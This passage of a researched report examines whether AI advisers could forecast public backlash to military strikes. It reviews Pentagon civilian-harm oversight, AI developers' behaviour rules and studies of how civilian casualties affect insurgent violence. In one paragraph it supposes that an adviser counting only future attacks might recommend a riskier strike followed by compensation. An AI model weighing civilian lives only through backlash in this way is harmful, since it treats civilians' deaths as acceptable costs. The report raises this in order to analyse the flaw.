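### Who checks afterwards?

An AI adviser can learn how people react to strikes only if someone records what the strikes did. Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results. He added that militaries rarely ask for civilian-harm prevention features in AI tools, "so they don't ...".

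The Pentagon's 2022 Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan might have helped supply the missing forecast of political reactions. It called for teams to advise commanders on how operations affect people living nearby, which is fairly close to such a forecast. In 2025 the Pentagon moved to close the offices responsible for the plan.

The public record has also become thinner. The US command for Africa stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, according to *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026). By early December 2026, it had acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia that year. Some reviews continue. In a report that Congress requires, the Pentagon accepted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians (Airwars, *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes*, 2026). The report became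 public more than a year after the strikes, too late to guide the next quarter's targeting.

Official records can also systematically understate civilian harm. During the 2019 raid that killed the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat, who lost an arm, said that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. A forecasting system trained on the military's files would count the strike as one that harmed no civilians, though people in Barisha might remember it differently.

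Congress has concentrated on controlling the software. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to systems that influence planning, target development and recommendations to attack. Senators have also proposed limits, but *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) finds that protections for civilians still have important gaps.

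Hudson wants Congress to go further. If credible evidence of grave civilian harm emerged, use of the AI system in comparable missions would stop until an independent review had examined the data and the approval process. The Pentagon would also have to explain the system's role publicly. These rules would not require anyone to forecast political reactions, but they would produce some of the records a forecaster needs.

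### What AI companies ask of general assistants

Officials can also take advice from general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers publish rules on how the models should behave, which cover harm and manipulation in some detail.

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to weigh harm to third parties and society as well as the wishes of the person it is helping. Anthropic compares Claude to a building contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect other people. When deciding whether to help with something risky, Claude should consider how likely, severe and reversible the harm would be, and how many people it would affect. Claude must not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason.

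The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec likewise tell models to avoid contributing to serious harm. They prohibit models from helping to manipulate the political views of particular people or groups, but permit persuasive political writing for a general audience.

Neither document calls for a model to forecast how the public will react to the actions it recommends. The rules on harm do not cover this, because backlash is not always proportionate to harm. A road charge might do drivers little harm and still force the council from office, whereas a quiet cut to a service for a few hundred disabled people might do great harm and provoke no reaction. An assistant that follows those rules would be more cautious about the cut, but would have no particular reason to warn the council about the backlash to the charge.

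Anthropic wants Claude to volunteer information that a user would probably want. This general duty is the nearest thing to a reason for Claude to raise political reactions. A council planning a road charge, for example, would presumably want to know that it might lose the next election. A capable assistant may well mention this risk unprompted, but Anthropic does not specify when Claude should do so, or whether it should give a probability. Companies and researchers have built separate tools to simulate public reactions, but clients have to seek them out.

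Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about a different kind of rule, one that limits what a client may do with the model. According to CSIS, the company refused to drop terms that restricted the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled it a supply chain risk, and by September was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A client could comply with all of Anthropic's terms and still receive advice that ignores how people will react.

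## Does harming civilians strengthen an insurgency?

American bombing in Vietnam appears to have strengthened the Viet Cong. By 2009, American commanders in Afghanistan believed their own operations could also strengthen the insurgency they were fighting. General Stanley McChrystal, who took command there that summer, told his troops that if they killed two insurgents out of ten, they might face twenty instead of eight, because the dead men's relatives would want revenge. He had already told the Senate that avoiding harm to civilians was "essential to our credibility", even when it made the soldiers' task harder.

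*The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter and colleagues, 2010) notes that soldiers were accepting greater danger, and some were dying, on the theory that sparing civilians would help militarily. The theory could have been wrong, since violence might instead frighten people into staying out of the fight, as some American leaders had expected in Vietnam. McChrystal's arithmetic was about dead insurgents, but the paper tests the related claim about civilians by tracking what insurgents did after foreign troops killed or wounded them.

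### Four ways a death could change the fighting

Suppose a patrol kills a farmer while fighting near his village. Condra and colleagues distinguish four ways his death could affect later attacks.

| Mechanism | What happens | When attacks change | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenge | The farmer's relatives and neighbours join the insurgents | Mostly a slow rise, since new fighters take time to absorb | Near the village |
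| Propaganda | People who never knew him hear of his death and join | Slow rise | Elsewhere too |
| Information | Villagers stop telling soldiers where the bombs and fighters are | Quick rise that fades | Wherever people stop talking |
| Capacity | The patrol took the risk because an important commander was nearby, and it killed him too | Quick fall that fades | Near the village |

Capacity, unlike the other three, doesn't involve anyone reacting to the farmer's death. Soldiers may accept more risk to civilians when a target is valuable, so civilian deaths tend to coincide with damage to the insurgents. A researcher who overlooked this could conclude that killing civilians reduces violence.

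The mechanisms also imply different effects when insurgents cause the deaths. If villagers choose whom to help based on who is hurting them, a Taliban bomb that kills a farmer should lead to more tips to the soldiers and fewer attacks.

Condra and colleagues expected troop numbers to affect whether harming civilians changes insurgent violence mainly through information or through recruitment. In their model, insurgents need fighters and organisation to produce violence, and soldiers prevent some of it. Soldiers prevent more when there are many of them and when civilians tell them where to look. When there are more troops, a tip is more useful because someone can act on it, and a new recruit adds less because he is more likely to be caught. Iraq had far more troops for its population than Afghanistan, so the model predicts that violence would respond mainly to information in Iraq and to recruitment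 in Afghanistan.

### What happened in Afghanistan

The international force in Afghanistan kept its own count of civilian casualties, both dead and wounded. Condra and colleagues used its records from January 2009 to March 2010, which list 4,077 casualties in 2,118 incidents. They combined these with nearly 25,000 reports of combat and bombs, and grouped both by district and two-week period.

Insurgents caused more than 86 percent of the casualties, and many of the rest did not result from a choice of target. Air strikes accounted for only about 6 percent of the casualties the force caused, while road accidents accounted for more than 16 percent of those it caused among women and children. Software that ranks targets could therefore have prevented only some of the harm.

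As with the bombing in Vietnam, comparing violent districts with quiet ones would prove little, so the study relies on chance. Whether a stray round hits someone depends on where people happen to be standing. The district, the month and the recent level of fighting together explain 63 percent of the variation in attacks, but only 3 percent of the variation in casualties caused by the international force. Once a researcher adjusts for these factors, most of the remaining variation in casualties should be close to random.

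The researchers then compared periods within each district, adjusting for the recent trend in violence. Casualties did not predict a quick change in attacks, which counts against the information and capacity mechanisms. Over the following two months, however, improvised bombs became more common in districts where the international force had harmed civilians. Condra and colleagues trust this measure most because insurgents start almost all bomb incidents, whereas either side can start a gunfight. They found no clear increase in total attacks using the same method.

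To check for hidden causes, they also tested whether future casualties predicted past attacks, which should not happen if the casualties are the cause. The main short-run model for all attacks passed this test. But later casualties predicted earlier bombings in the short-run version, and nearly did so in one long-run version. Some of the apparent effect may therefore come from fighting that was already getting worse.

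A matching exercise gives stronger support. The researchers grouped district-periods that fell in the same quarter of the year and had the same ethnic mix, a similar current level of violence and a similar recent history. Within each group, they compared periods in which the international force had harmed more civilians with periods in which it had harmed fewer. Attacks had been about equally common in both sets of places before the casualties. Afterwards, attacks rose more where the force had harmed more civilians, and the difference peaked about 14 weeks later. Condra and colleagues conclude that violence stayed higher for up to six months.

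When insurgents caused the casualties, the study found no reliable change in later attacks. Harming civilians seems to have caused a backlash against the foreign troops but not against the Taliban. The Taliban may not have expected this, since they told fighters in their September 2009 rulebook to take the utmost care to avoid civilian deaths in suicide attacks.

### Was it revenge?

The revenge mechanism predicts a slow, local rise in attacks. Casualties in neighbouring districts had little or no effect, which Condra and colleagues take as evidence against propaganda as the cause. The reaction also came almost entirely from areas populated by Pashtuns, the ethnic group from which the Taliban mostly drew. The traditional Pashtun code places a high value on avenging a personal wrong.

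The study's evidence against the propaganda explanation is limited because its statistical model removes any change that occurs in every district in the same month. This keeps seasons and national events from distorting the results, but it would also remove the effect of a notorious air strike that angered the whole country at once. The study shows that an ordinary incident did not inflame the district next door, but it cannot measure the national effect of a famous one, such as the strike on the school in Minab.

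The ethnic difference, too, could have an explanation other than the Pashtun code. Mostly Pashtun districts had more than five times as many attacks per person as mostly non-Pashtun ones, so an angry Pashtun man may have been more likely to have an insurgent unit nearby to join.

Condra and colleagues did not count recruits but infer recruitment from attacks, assuming that new fighters take weeks to become useful while a loss of information has an immediate effect. If a village refuses to talk to soldiers for months after a death, however, bombings there would also rise slowly. Existing fighters could also have become bolder without any new ones joining.

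The difference matters to a client that wants to limit the damage. If relatives are joining the Taliban, settling the grievance with the family may help most. If neighbours have stopped reporting bombs, the army might do better to rebuild trust across the village or make it safer to inform.

### One extra attack, or six?

An adviser would need to know the size of the effect as well as its direction, and this study gives reason for caution about estimates of size. The first version by Condra and colleagues, from July 2010, reports that a typical incident, with two civilian casualties, leads to six additional attacks in an average district over the next six weeks. The October revision gives one additional attack in its abstract, main analysis and conclusion, but still gives six in its introduction.

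The estimates in the revision's appendix support neither figure. They relate casualties per 1,000 residents to attacks per 1,000 residents in each two-week period. Since both are per 1,000 residents, the size of the district cancels out. One casualty goes with between 0.031 and 0.097 additional attacks per two-week period, depending on when the six-week window starts. Two casualties over three such periods therefore give:

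2 × 3 × 0.031 ≈ 0.2 attacks, or 2 × 3 × 0.097 ≈ 0.6 attacks

If the window starts just after the two-week period of the incident, the result is 0.5. Even the upper end of the widest confidence interval gives only 0.8.

| Where the figure comes from | Additional attacks in six weeks |
|---|---|
| July text, and October introduction | 6 |
| October abstract, analysis and conclusion | 1 |
| July appendix, recalculated | 0.1 to 0.25 |
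| October appendix, recalculated | 0.2 to 0.6 |

The figure of six probably comes from a unit error. The July text treats the estimate as the effect of each casualty, when it is the effect of each casualty per 1,000 residents. Multiplying 0.03 by two casualties and by 83, for a district of 83,000 people, gives about five, and rounding in the 0.03 could explain the difference from six. The October text corrects the units, and its "one" may be 0.5 rounded up. Another result in the paper also suggests a figure below six. It links ten casualties to about one additional bomb over two months, which would be 0.2 of a bomb for a typical incident.

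An average district had about seven attacks every six weeks. Six more would nearly double the violence, while half an attack more would raise it by 7 percent. Suppose an adviser is assessing a raid that would prevent three attacks in total but harm two civilians. If the adviser counts only attacks, giving the civilians' lives no weight of their own, the raid is counterproductive with a backlash of six attacks but prevents a net 2.5 attacks with a backlash of 0.5.

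The six-week window also matters. If two casualties kept adding attacks for six months at the highest rate in the appendix, they would add about 2.5 in total, which would cancel most of the raid's benefit. A client who relied on a correct six-week figure could therefore misjudge the raid.

An adviser built on a language model might pick up the figure of six or the figure of one, depending on which version of the paper it had read and how much of it. Either would look like a finding from a serious study. It would be safer for the adviser to recalculate the effect from the underlying estimates and give the client a range, along with the period it covers.

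The study relies on chance variation to measure what happens when similar fighting harms more or fewer civilians. A commander also needs to know the effect of carrying out a raid in the first place, which the study does not measure. Even a raid that harms nobody may turn a village against the army if soldiers break down doors and frighten children.

### A different pattern in Iraq

Condra and colleagues found no lasting effect when they applied the same methods to Iraq. But Condra and Shapiro, in *Who Takes the Blame?* (2012), found a reaction when they looked at the same war week by week. They used press-based records of civilian deaths and military records of attacks in all 104 Iraqi districts from 2004 to early 2009.

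Attacks on the American-led Coalition and the Iraqi government rose in the week after the Coalition killed civilians and fell in the week after insurgents killed them. In the matching version of the analysis, the rise lasted between two and five weeks, much shorter than in Afghanistan.

Condra and Shapiro attribute this to changes in civilians' willingness to inform on insurgents. They think Iraqi insurgents had enough fighters but depended on their neighbours' silence. Both reactions were concentrated in the more urban districts, where more people can see what insurgents are doing and an informer is harder to identify. They also appeared in gun and bomb attacks, which expose insurgents to witnesses, but not in rocket and mortar attacks, which insurgents can launch from a distance.

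Revenge may still have played a part. As Condra and Shapiro point out, a grieving man who wants to hurt the Coalition can do so by withholding information, which is much less risky than joining a militia. The evidence from Iraq is about whether civilians withheld information, rather than their motives for doing so.

The direction of the Iraqi result is fairly well supported, but its size is even less certain than that of the Afghan result. Each estimate below is the number of additional attacks per 100,000 people that follow one death caused by the Coalition.

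| Estimate | Attacks per 100,000 people, next week | Two deaths in an average district |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, published article | 0.0027 | 0.015 |
| Early draft from 2010 | 0.038 | 0.2 |
| Matching, published article | 0.16 | 0.9 |

The largest estimate is about sixty times the smallest, and both appear in the same article. Condra and Shapiro caution that the two methods use different samples and do not match exactly. A few weeks with very high death tolls may also pull the regression figure down, if the hundredth death in a week adds less to people's anger than the first. An adviser using the regression figure would tell a commander to ignore the reaction, but the matching figure implies nearly one more attack for each typical incident.

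For deaths caused by insurgents, the two methods agree more closely on the size of the effect, but the estimate from matching is too uncertain to rule out zero. The article reports that a typical insurgent incident in a mixed district, one where no ethnic or religious group dominates, leads to 3.6 fewer attacks. Its own estimate implies about 0.4 fewer, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. The abstract also reports no reaction against the Coalition in mixed districts, although both methods found one there.

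The article covers only attacks in the short term. Condra and Shapiro leave open the possibility that an operation increases attacks for a few weeks but still helps end the war, for instance by leading to a settlement.

### Telephone tips

Condra and Shapiro had no data on informing, because the American military kept its records of tips secret. Shaver and Shapiro later obtained some of these records for *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* (2016). The records cover 13 Iraqi provinces for 60 weeks, from June 2007 to July 2008, and include tips to both Iraqi and Coalition forces.

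A province produced about 0.8 fewer tips in the week after each civilian casualty the Coalition caused, and about 0.5 more after each one insurgents caused. In the median week in which insurgents killed civilians, they killed four, which implies two more tips, or roughly a tenth of the weekly average. That could matter a good deal, since a single tip sometimes led soldiers to a large store of weapons or an important insurgent.

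Insurgents seem to have taken the tip lines seriously. They vandalised billboards advertising them, and American officials recorded that three out of four calls were harassment or death threats.

Shaver and Shapiro suggest why people might react more strongly to harm by the Coalition than to harm by insurgents. Most Iraqis never informed on anyone, so someone angry with the Coalition could keep quiet without attracting attention, while someone angry with the insurgents had to make a call that could lead to torture and death if the insurgents found out. The estimates fit this idea, but in the main analysis the difference between 0.8 and 0.5 could easily be due to chance.

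This is the most direct evidence for any of the four mechanisms, because it measures what civilians did instead of inferring it from what insurgents did. But it covers only the first half of the chain, since the study does not trace the missing tips to particular raids that never took place or to the attacks those raids would have prevented. The period was also unusual because many Sunni Arabs had recently turned against the insurgents, and officials could not find records for other years.

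### Can a casualty count stand in for a forecast?

These studies suggest that estimating casualties would be a poor substitute for forecasting backlash. Two casualties in a Pashtun district could lead to months of extra bombings, while two in an Iraqi city led to a few weeks of extra attacks. When insurgents caused the harm, attacks did not rise, and in Iraq they probably fell.

Who the victims are may matter too. In the Afghan study's appendix, bombings increase nearly twice as much for each woman harmed as for each man.

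The same differences make it risky to apply a forecast from one war to another. A system trained on Iraqi records would learn that reactions fade quickly and that insurgents also face a backlash when they kill civilians. In Afghanistan, its forecasts would have led commanders to expect the backlash to pass after a few weeks, when it had not yet reached its peak. Troop numbers and the balance between city and countryside might explain the contrast, but with only two wars to compare, many other differences could explain it equally well.

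### What the client does afterwards

The reaction also depends on how the army behaves after the harm is done. In a 2019 study in the journal *International Organization*, the political scientist Jason Lyall examined an American programme that helped Afghan civilians harmed in the war. The programme investigated about a thousand incidents and delivered aid after roughly half of them, and which incidents led to aid was close to random. Insurgents later attacked the international force less often where the aid arrived than where it did not.

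An adviser can therefore compare more options than striking or not striking. It could forecast how people would react to a raid with and without prompt help for any victims. Helping a family also differs from manipulating it, because the family receives something real and remains free to stay angry.

Commanders may treat compensation as a substitute for taking care to avoid harming civilians. If a model predicts that aid will remove most of the backlash, an adviser that counts only future attacks may recommend a riskier strike followed by a payment, because it considers a civilian's death only through the attacks that relatives' anger might cause.

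## When does violence against civilians not produce backlash?

Armies that harmed civilians in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq mostly faced more insurgent activity afterwards. But Russian artillery in Chechnya seems to have had the opposite effect, at least for a few months. Lyall (2009) found in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* that insurgents attacked less often in villages that the Russian army had recently shelled.

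Indiscriminate violence, such as shelling a village, harms people because of where they are, while selective violence targets particular people because of something they did. Most scholars expected indiscriminate violence to backfire, and one review that Lyall cites lists 45 historical cases in which it did. But armies keep using it, which suggests that it doesn't always fail.

### Shelled and unshelled villages

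Two Russian bases had 147 Chechen settlements within range. Between June 2000 and December 2005, Russian forces there shelled 73 of these settlements in 159 strikes, killing at least 265 people. Lyall paired each shelled village with one that was not shelled at the time but was similar in population, poverty, altitude and other fixed features. The two villages in each pair had also seen similar numbers of insurgent attacks and Russian sweeps (in which soldiers sealed off a village and searched it) over the previous 90 days.

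| | Attacks in the 90 days before | Attacks in the 90 days after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelled villages | 2.11 | 1.50 | −0.61 |
| Similar unshelled villages | 2.15 | 2.05 | −0.10 |

Attacks fell by 0.51 more per strike in the shelled villages than in villages that were not shelled, a difference equal to 24 percent of the shelled villages' earlier level. Over 159 strikes, that comes to about 81 fewer attacks, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 28 to 136.

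Lyall suggests that heavy shelling can cut insurgents off from supplies and recruits, and that even lighter shelling can turn villagers against them. If insurgents draw fire on a village and cannot protect it, villagers may press them to stop. Both effects could occur without villagers viewing the Russians more favourably, and the study did not measure what villagers thought.

### How random was the shelling?

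The comparison is fair only if the army did not choose villages where insurgent attacks were about to decline anyway. Lyall argues that the army mostly shelled without selecting particular villages. The base at Shali, which accounted for 71 percent of the shelling, used "harassment and interdiction" fire, a standard pattern of barrages at random times, without evidence of enemy movement, meant to make insurgents feel unsafe wherever they went. At the other base, Khankala, Lyall mainly blames drunkenness and accidents, citing prosecutions of soldiers and a commander who said they "get drunk as pigs, lob out a few shells". None of eight village characteristics was much better than chance at predicting which villages were shelled.

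In the working-paper version of *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, Lyall called the strikes random and the study a natural experiment. But gunners who fire at random times may still choose their targets deliberately, and in the published article Lyall accepts that the army may have had private information about particular villages. He also concedes in a note that matching takes the study outside the framework of a natural experiment. Matching can correct only for recorded factors, and Lyall matched villages on altitude but not on forest. Siroky and Dzutsati (2015) suggest in *The Empire Strikes Back* that governments are more likely to use indiscriminate violence in forested and ethnically homogeneous areas, where information about insurgents is harder to get.

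A more damaging criticism is that revenge came after the 90 days. Souleimanov and Siroky (2016) argue this in *Random or Retributive?*, using ethnographic evidence from Chechen villages. After random shelling, revenge came in the same area but at least six months later. When the army had punished a village for an earlier attack, avengers waited at least nine months and struck elsewhere, so as not to bring more punishment on their own people. A study that counts attacks in the village for 90 days would miss both kinds of revenge.

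Lyall had anticipated part of this. Attacks did not rise in villages within five kilometres of a shelled one, and the first attack after a strike was most likely to come within two weeks. But these villages averaged about two attacks every 90 days, so the first one after a strike may have been unrelated to it, and its timing is weak evidence of how long revenge takes.

The ethnographic evidence also has a weakness that Lyall identified in earlier research of this kind. Researchers can ask people why they became insurgents after an atrocity, but they don't hear from those who considered it and stayed at home. Accounts of delayed revenge show that it happened, but not that it outweighed the attacks that shelling prevented. The brief local fall in attacks is fairly credible, while the effect on the whole war over a year or two remains unknown.

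### Zhukov's threshold

Zhukov (2022), in *Repression Works (just not in moderation)*, proposes a way to reconcile the conflicting findings. In his theory, government violence increases rebellion at low and moderate levels and suppresses it at extreme levels.

In this argument, civilians mainly want to survive. They can support the government, support the rebels or stay neutral, and they choose whatever looks safest. Each side therefore tries to make supporting the other more dangerous. Rebels often know better than the government who their enemies are. Suppose three of every four rebel bullets hit a government supporter, while only one of every four government bullets hits a rebel supporter. The government must then fire three times as many bullets to do equal damage, and most of them will hit the wrong people or nobody.

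If the rebels can match each escalation, more government violence brings more rebel violence. But they have limited fighters and ammunition. Once the government escalates beyond what they can match, supporting the rebels becomes the more dangerous choice, even if the government is killing more innocent people, so the rebels can no longer replace their losses and the rebellion shrinks.

Zhukov tested this on Chechnya from 2000 to 2012, using records from the Russian human rights group Memorial. They contain 35,130 incidents of government violence, from arrests to air strikes, and 9,451 of rebel violence. The study relates government operations in each district and month to rebel attacks the following month, giving less weight to operations that local conditions made likely.

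A smooth curve fitted to these data predicts fewer than one rebel attack after a month without government operations, 18 after a month with 100, and fewer than one again after a month with 250. A second model, which allows a sudden break in the relationship, places the break at 187 operations a month, where predicted attacks drop from 297 to under 20.

The figure of 297 is not believable as a forecast, because no district in the data had more than 64 rebel attacks in a month. The model uses the logarithm of attacks, so a steady rise in the logarithm becomes an exponential rise in attacks. The average district had only 17 government operations a month, and Zhukov acknowledges that most observations lie at the low end. The downward part of the curve therefore depends on a small number of very violent months.

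The level of force in an ordinary month in Chechnya was thus in the range where more force brought more attacks, which seems to conflict with Lyall's finding from the same war. One possible reason is that Zhukov counted attacks across whole districts. If fighters avenged the shelling of a village by attacking elsewhere in the district, attacks could fall in the village and rise in the district. Zhukov also counted an arrest and an artillery barrage as one operation each, although people may react to them quite differently.

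### Where is the threshold?

Zhukov found the same pattern in most of the 71 countries examined with four international databases. As repression increased, rebel violence first rose and then fell in 60 to 96 percent of countries, depending on the database and the model. These estimates adjust less thoroughly than the Chechen ones for why a government used force in a particular place.

The level at which violence began to fall varied widely. Zhukov measured it in standard deviations (how much months normally differ) above a country's monthly average. Governments that started the conflict with many secret police agencies reached that level sooner, perhaps because they knew better whom to arrest.

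| Median threshold, in standard deviations above the average month | Smooth curve | Curve with a break |
|---|---|---|
| Many secret police agencies | 5.7 | 1.3 |
| Fewer secret police agencies | 11.5 | 3.9 |

The estimated threshold depends more on the choice of model than on the type of government. For the same type of government, the smooth curve puts the threshold roughly three to four times as far above average as the curve with a break does. The smooth curve also gives countries with free political discussion a higher threshold, as Zhukov expected, while the curve with a break gives them a lower one.

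Many governments never reach that level of violence. Some lack the soldiers or ammunition, and others hold back because of law, treaties or conscience. In Zhukov's main results, repression always increased rebellion in 2 to 12 percent of countries. In a later table, which uses the model with a break, the share is 40 percent among governments that had ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights and 2 percent among those that had not. The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile, but both include some governments for which every increase in force made things worse.

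The theory can explain almost any result afterwards, because one can always say that repression failed below the government's threshold or succeeded above it. A forecaster needs to know the threshold in advance, but in Zhukov's account even the combatants cannot know it until they escalate. A client searching for it would therefore have to kill people.

### Hospitals in Syria

In north-western Syria, government and Russian forces repeatedly bombed hospitals in rebel-held areas. Schwab, Krause and Massoud (2023), in *The bombing of hospitals and local violence dynamics in civil wars*, examined 119 strikes on 80 medical facilities between 2017 and 2020. A revised version, *The Bombing of Hospitals and Rebel Responses in Civil War*, appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in December 2025.

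The working paper divides the region into 18 districts and follows them for 209 weeks. It compares districts where a hospital was hit with others with a similar recent history of fighting and bombing. In the week after a strike, fighting between rebels and government forces killed about 15 more people than it otherwise would have. By the third week, the difference was close to zero.

The study counts combat deaths on both sides, which could rise because either side attacked more, so Schwab and colleagues sorted the fighting by who started it. Rebel attacks accounted for about 2.3 extra deaths, a statistically significant increase, and government attacks for about 1.2, which could be chance. Almost 10 came from clashes with no record of who started them. The former head of the health authority in Idlib, the main rebel-held province, told the researchers that the government destroyed hospitals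 as a first step in entering an area. Some of the extra deaths may therefore have come from an offensive the government had already planned.

Schwab and colleagues reply that strikes on hospitals continued in every rebel-held district, whether or not there was an offensive, and that they adjusted for other bombing of civilians. Their interviews also suggest why the rebels would retaliate. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the dominant rebel group, claimed to govern and defend the province, so doing nothing made it look weak, and people asked why it was not fighting harder. The rebels also needed no new recruits to retaliate within days, often with rockets or artillery, whereas the Afghan reaction took months to peak.

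### Demolished houses

During the second intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000, Israel demolished houses for two reasons. Punitive demolitions destroyed the homes of people involved in attacks. Precautionary demolitions cleared houses because of where they stood, for example near a border or overlooking a main road. Researchers can therefore compare selective and indiscriminate force by the same army in the same conflict.

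Freedman and Klor (2022), in *When Deterrence Backfires*, combined records of demolitions with 25 opinion polls of about 1,200 Palestinians each. They looked at whether support for peace negotiations and for Fatah, the faction they treat as moderate, changed in a district after demolitions there. They adjusted for deaths, border closures and trends across all districts.

Punitive demolitions had no clear effect on support for Fatah or for negotiations. For every 100 houses destroyed in precautionary demolitions, support fell by about 5 percentage points for Fatah and 10 points for negotiations, and the drop lasted at least 12 weeks. Peace Science Digest's *How Indiscriminate Counterterrorism Can Backfire*, a summary of the study, adds that people from districts where opinion hardened after these demolitions killed more Israelis over the following 90 to 180 days. This inference assumes that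 demolitions led to killings only by changing public opinion, but they could also have provoked individual attackers directly.

The data on precautionary demolitions cover only 2004 and 2005, and about two-thirds of the houses stood in Rafah, at the southern end of Gaza. The result for punitive demolitions is not entirely consistent either. In one model that includes both policies, support for negotiations also falls in the four weeks after punitive demolitions, although the effect is no longer detectable at eight weeks. Freedman and Klor advise caution about applying their results elsewhere.

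Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor (2015), in *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism*, found that suicide attacks dropped immediately after punitive demolitions, while precautionary demolitions increased them. Punitive demolitions thus reduced attacks without making Palestinians more moderate. The most likely explanation is that potential attackers feared for their families' homes. An AI adviser would be wrong to interpret the drop in attacks as growing acceptance.

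### People who could leave

Among Syrians who fled to Turkey, too, anger did not become support for rebels. For *When Exit is an Option*, Fabbe, Hazlett and Sinmazdemir (2017) surveyed refugees in four Turkish provinces in 2016. Some had lost their homes to barrel bombs, crude weapons that the Syrian government dropped from the air and could not aim precisely. Within a small enough area, it was more or less chance whose house a bomb destroyed, so the researchers could compare these refugees with similar ones who had not lost homes this way.

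Those who had lost homes were 20 percentage points more likely to see President Assad's government as a threat to their safety. They were no more likely to support the opposition, and slightly more likely to say that no side represented them. But they were still interested in politics. They followed events in Syria more closely, did more voluntary work among refugees, and were less willing to help save the life of a member of the regime.

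Fabbe and colleagues think the chance to leave explains this. Someone trapped in a war may need an armed group's protection, while a refugee can reject both the side that dropped the bomb and the side that failed to stop it. This is plausible, but the survey could not test it directly because everyone in it had left Syria. Syrians who responded to a barrel bomb by joining the rebels were probably still in the country or dead, so the survey would not have included them.

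An army can also mistake civilian flight for success. *Exploring relationships between conflict intensity, forced displacement, and healthcare attacks*, the Joint Data Center's summary of research on 22 Syrian districts, links four or more attacks on health care in a month to more than double the risk of displacement. If enough people leave, insurgents lose the neighbours who fed and hid them, and may attack less because the area has emptied. Lyall recorded village populations in 2000, before the shelling began, so the Chechen results cannot show how much of the drop in insurgent attacks came from people leaving.

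### Why the same act gets different reactions

The selectivity of violence clearly matters in the Palestinian case, but it cannot explain every case, since the shelling in Chechnya was about as unselective as violence can be. How the affected public sees an act also matters. Punitive demolitions made relatives homeless along with the attacker, yet Palestinians apparently saw them as punishment of a particular person.

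Control of territory affects how civilians can act on their anger. In Chechnya, about 80,000 Russian soldiers occupied an area roughly the size of New Jersey, and small insurgent bands lived among villagers who could ask them to stop fighting. In Idlib, front lines separated the two sides, so civilians had to cross the front to change sides. Staying neutral did not protect them from air strikes.

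Both groups of rebels depended on local people, but this dependence may have restrained the Chechens and pushed the Syrians to fight harder. The reason could be whom people blamed. Villagers who think insurgents brought the shelling on them want fewer attacks, but people who expect the government to bomb them whatever they do have no reason to ask for restraint. Neither study measured blame across a whole population, so this is a guess, though a forecaster could test it with surveys.

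Two studies may also disagree because they measured different outcomes. After bombings in northern Syria, combat deaths rose for a week, people left, and refugees came to fear the government more without supporting its opponents. These findings are compatible, but a client who asks only whether bombing "works" could get a different answer from each.

### Taking a forecast to another war

A system trained on Iraqi records would mispredict how long the Afghan reaction lasted. One trained on Lyall's Chechen villages could get even the direction wrong in Idlib, forecasting less fighting after a hospital strike when fighting increased. More Chechen data would make the system more confident in a relationship that held under Chechen conditions, without correcting the error in Idlib.

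The threshold creates a similar problem even if every country's curve has the same shape. Zhukov's smooth curve for Chechnya peaks at around 125 operations a month. If another country's curve had the same shape but were twice as wide, rebel attacks there would be near their peak at 250 operations a month, but a system trained on Chechnya would predict fewer than one.

Training on many wars would help, but the system would still have to identify which of them a new war resembles. That would require facts such as who controls the area, whether people can leave and whom they blame, which may be the hardest facts to get in the first weeks of a war. Developers could test the system by training it on all the wars but one and checking its forecasts for that one. Leaving out random months from every war would be a much easier test, because the training data would already show how people in each place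 react.

The training data also need to include more than one outcome. If the only label is the number of attacks, a village that has accepted the government looks the same as one that is terrified, one that has emptied, and one whose young men are waiting nine months to take revenge, though the army should expect something different from each. Surveys and displacement records could separate some of these cases, and a longer follow-up could detect delayed revenge. Without such data, an adviser can still forecast attacks for the next 90 days, but it should tell the client that a low number may not mean the village is at peace.

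## How accurately can AI forecast political events and conflict?

A backlash forecast can help a client only if the system that makes it is usually accurate. The closest evidence comes from forecasting tournaments on elections, wars and prices, and from early-warning systems that predict deaths in armed conflict. In the tournaments, AI systems now do about as well as the best human forecasters. Their record on conflict is weaker, partly because much of the research used old models.

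### How researchers score a forecast

The most common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an adviser gives a city's new road charge a 0.4 chance of repeal:

- If the council repeals the charge, the score is (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36.
- If the charge survives, the score is (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16.

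Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 0.5 to every question always gets 0.25. A forecaster who believes the chance is 0.4 can expect the best score by saying 0.4, so there is no incentive to exaggerate.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 40 percent chance happen about 40 percent of the time. The adviser that habitually forecasts a 0.4 chance of repeal when only one launch in four ends in repeal is badly calibrated, with an average Brier score of 0.21. An adviser that always forecast 0.25 would be perfectly calibrated and score 0.19, although its forecasts wouldn't show a city whether its own charge was safer than most. The scores differ by only 0.02, yet the first adviser wrongly recommends phasing in the charge, while the second rightly recommends launching it at once. An average score therefore can't show whether a system is accurate enough for a particular decision.

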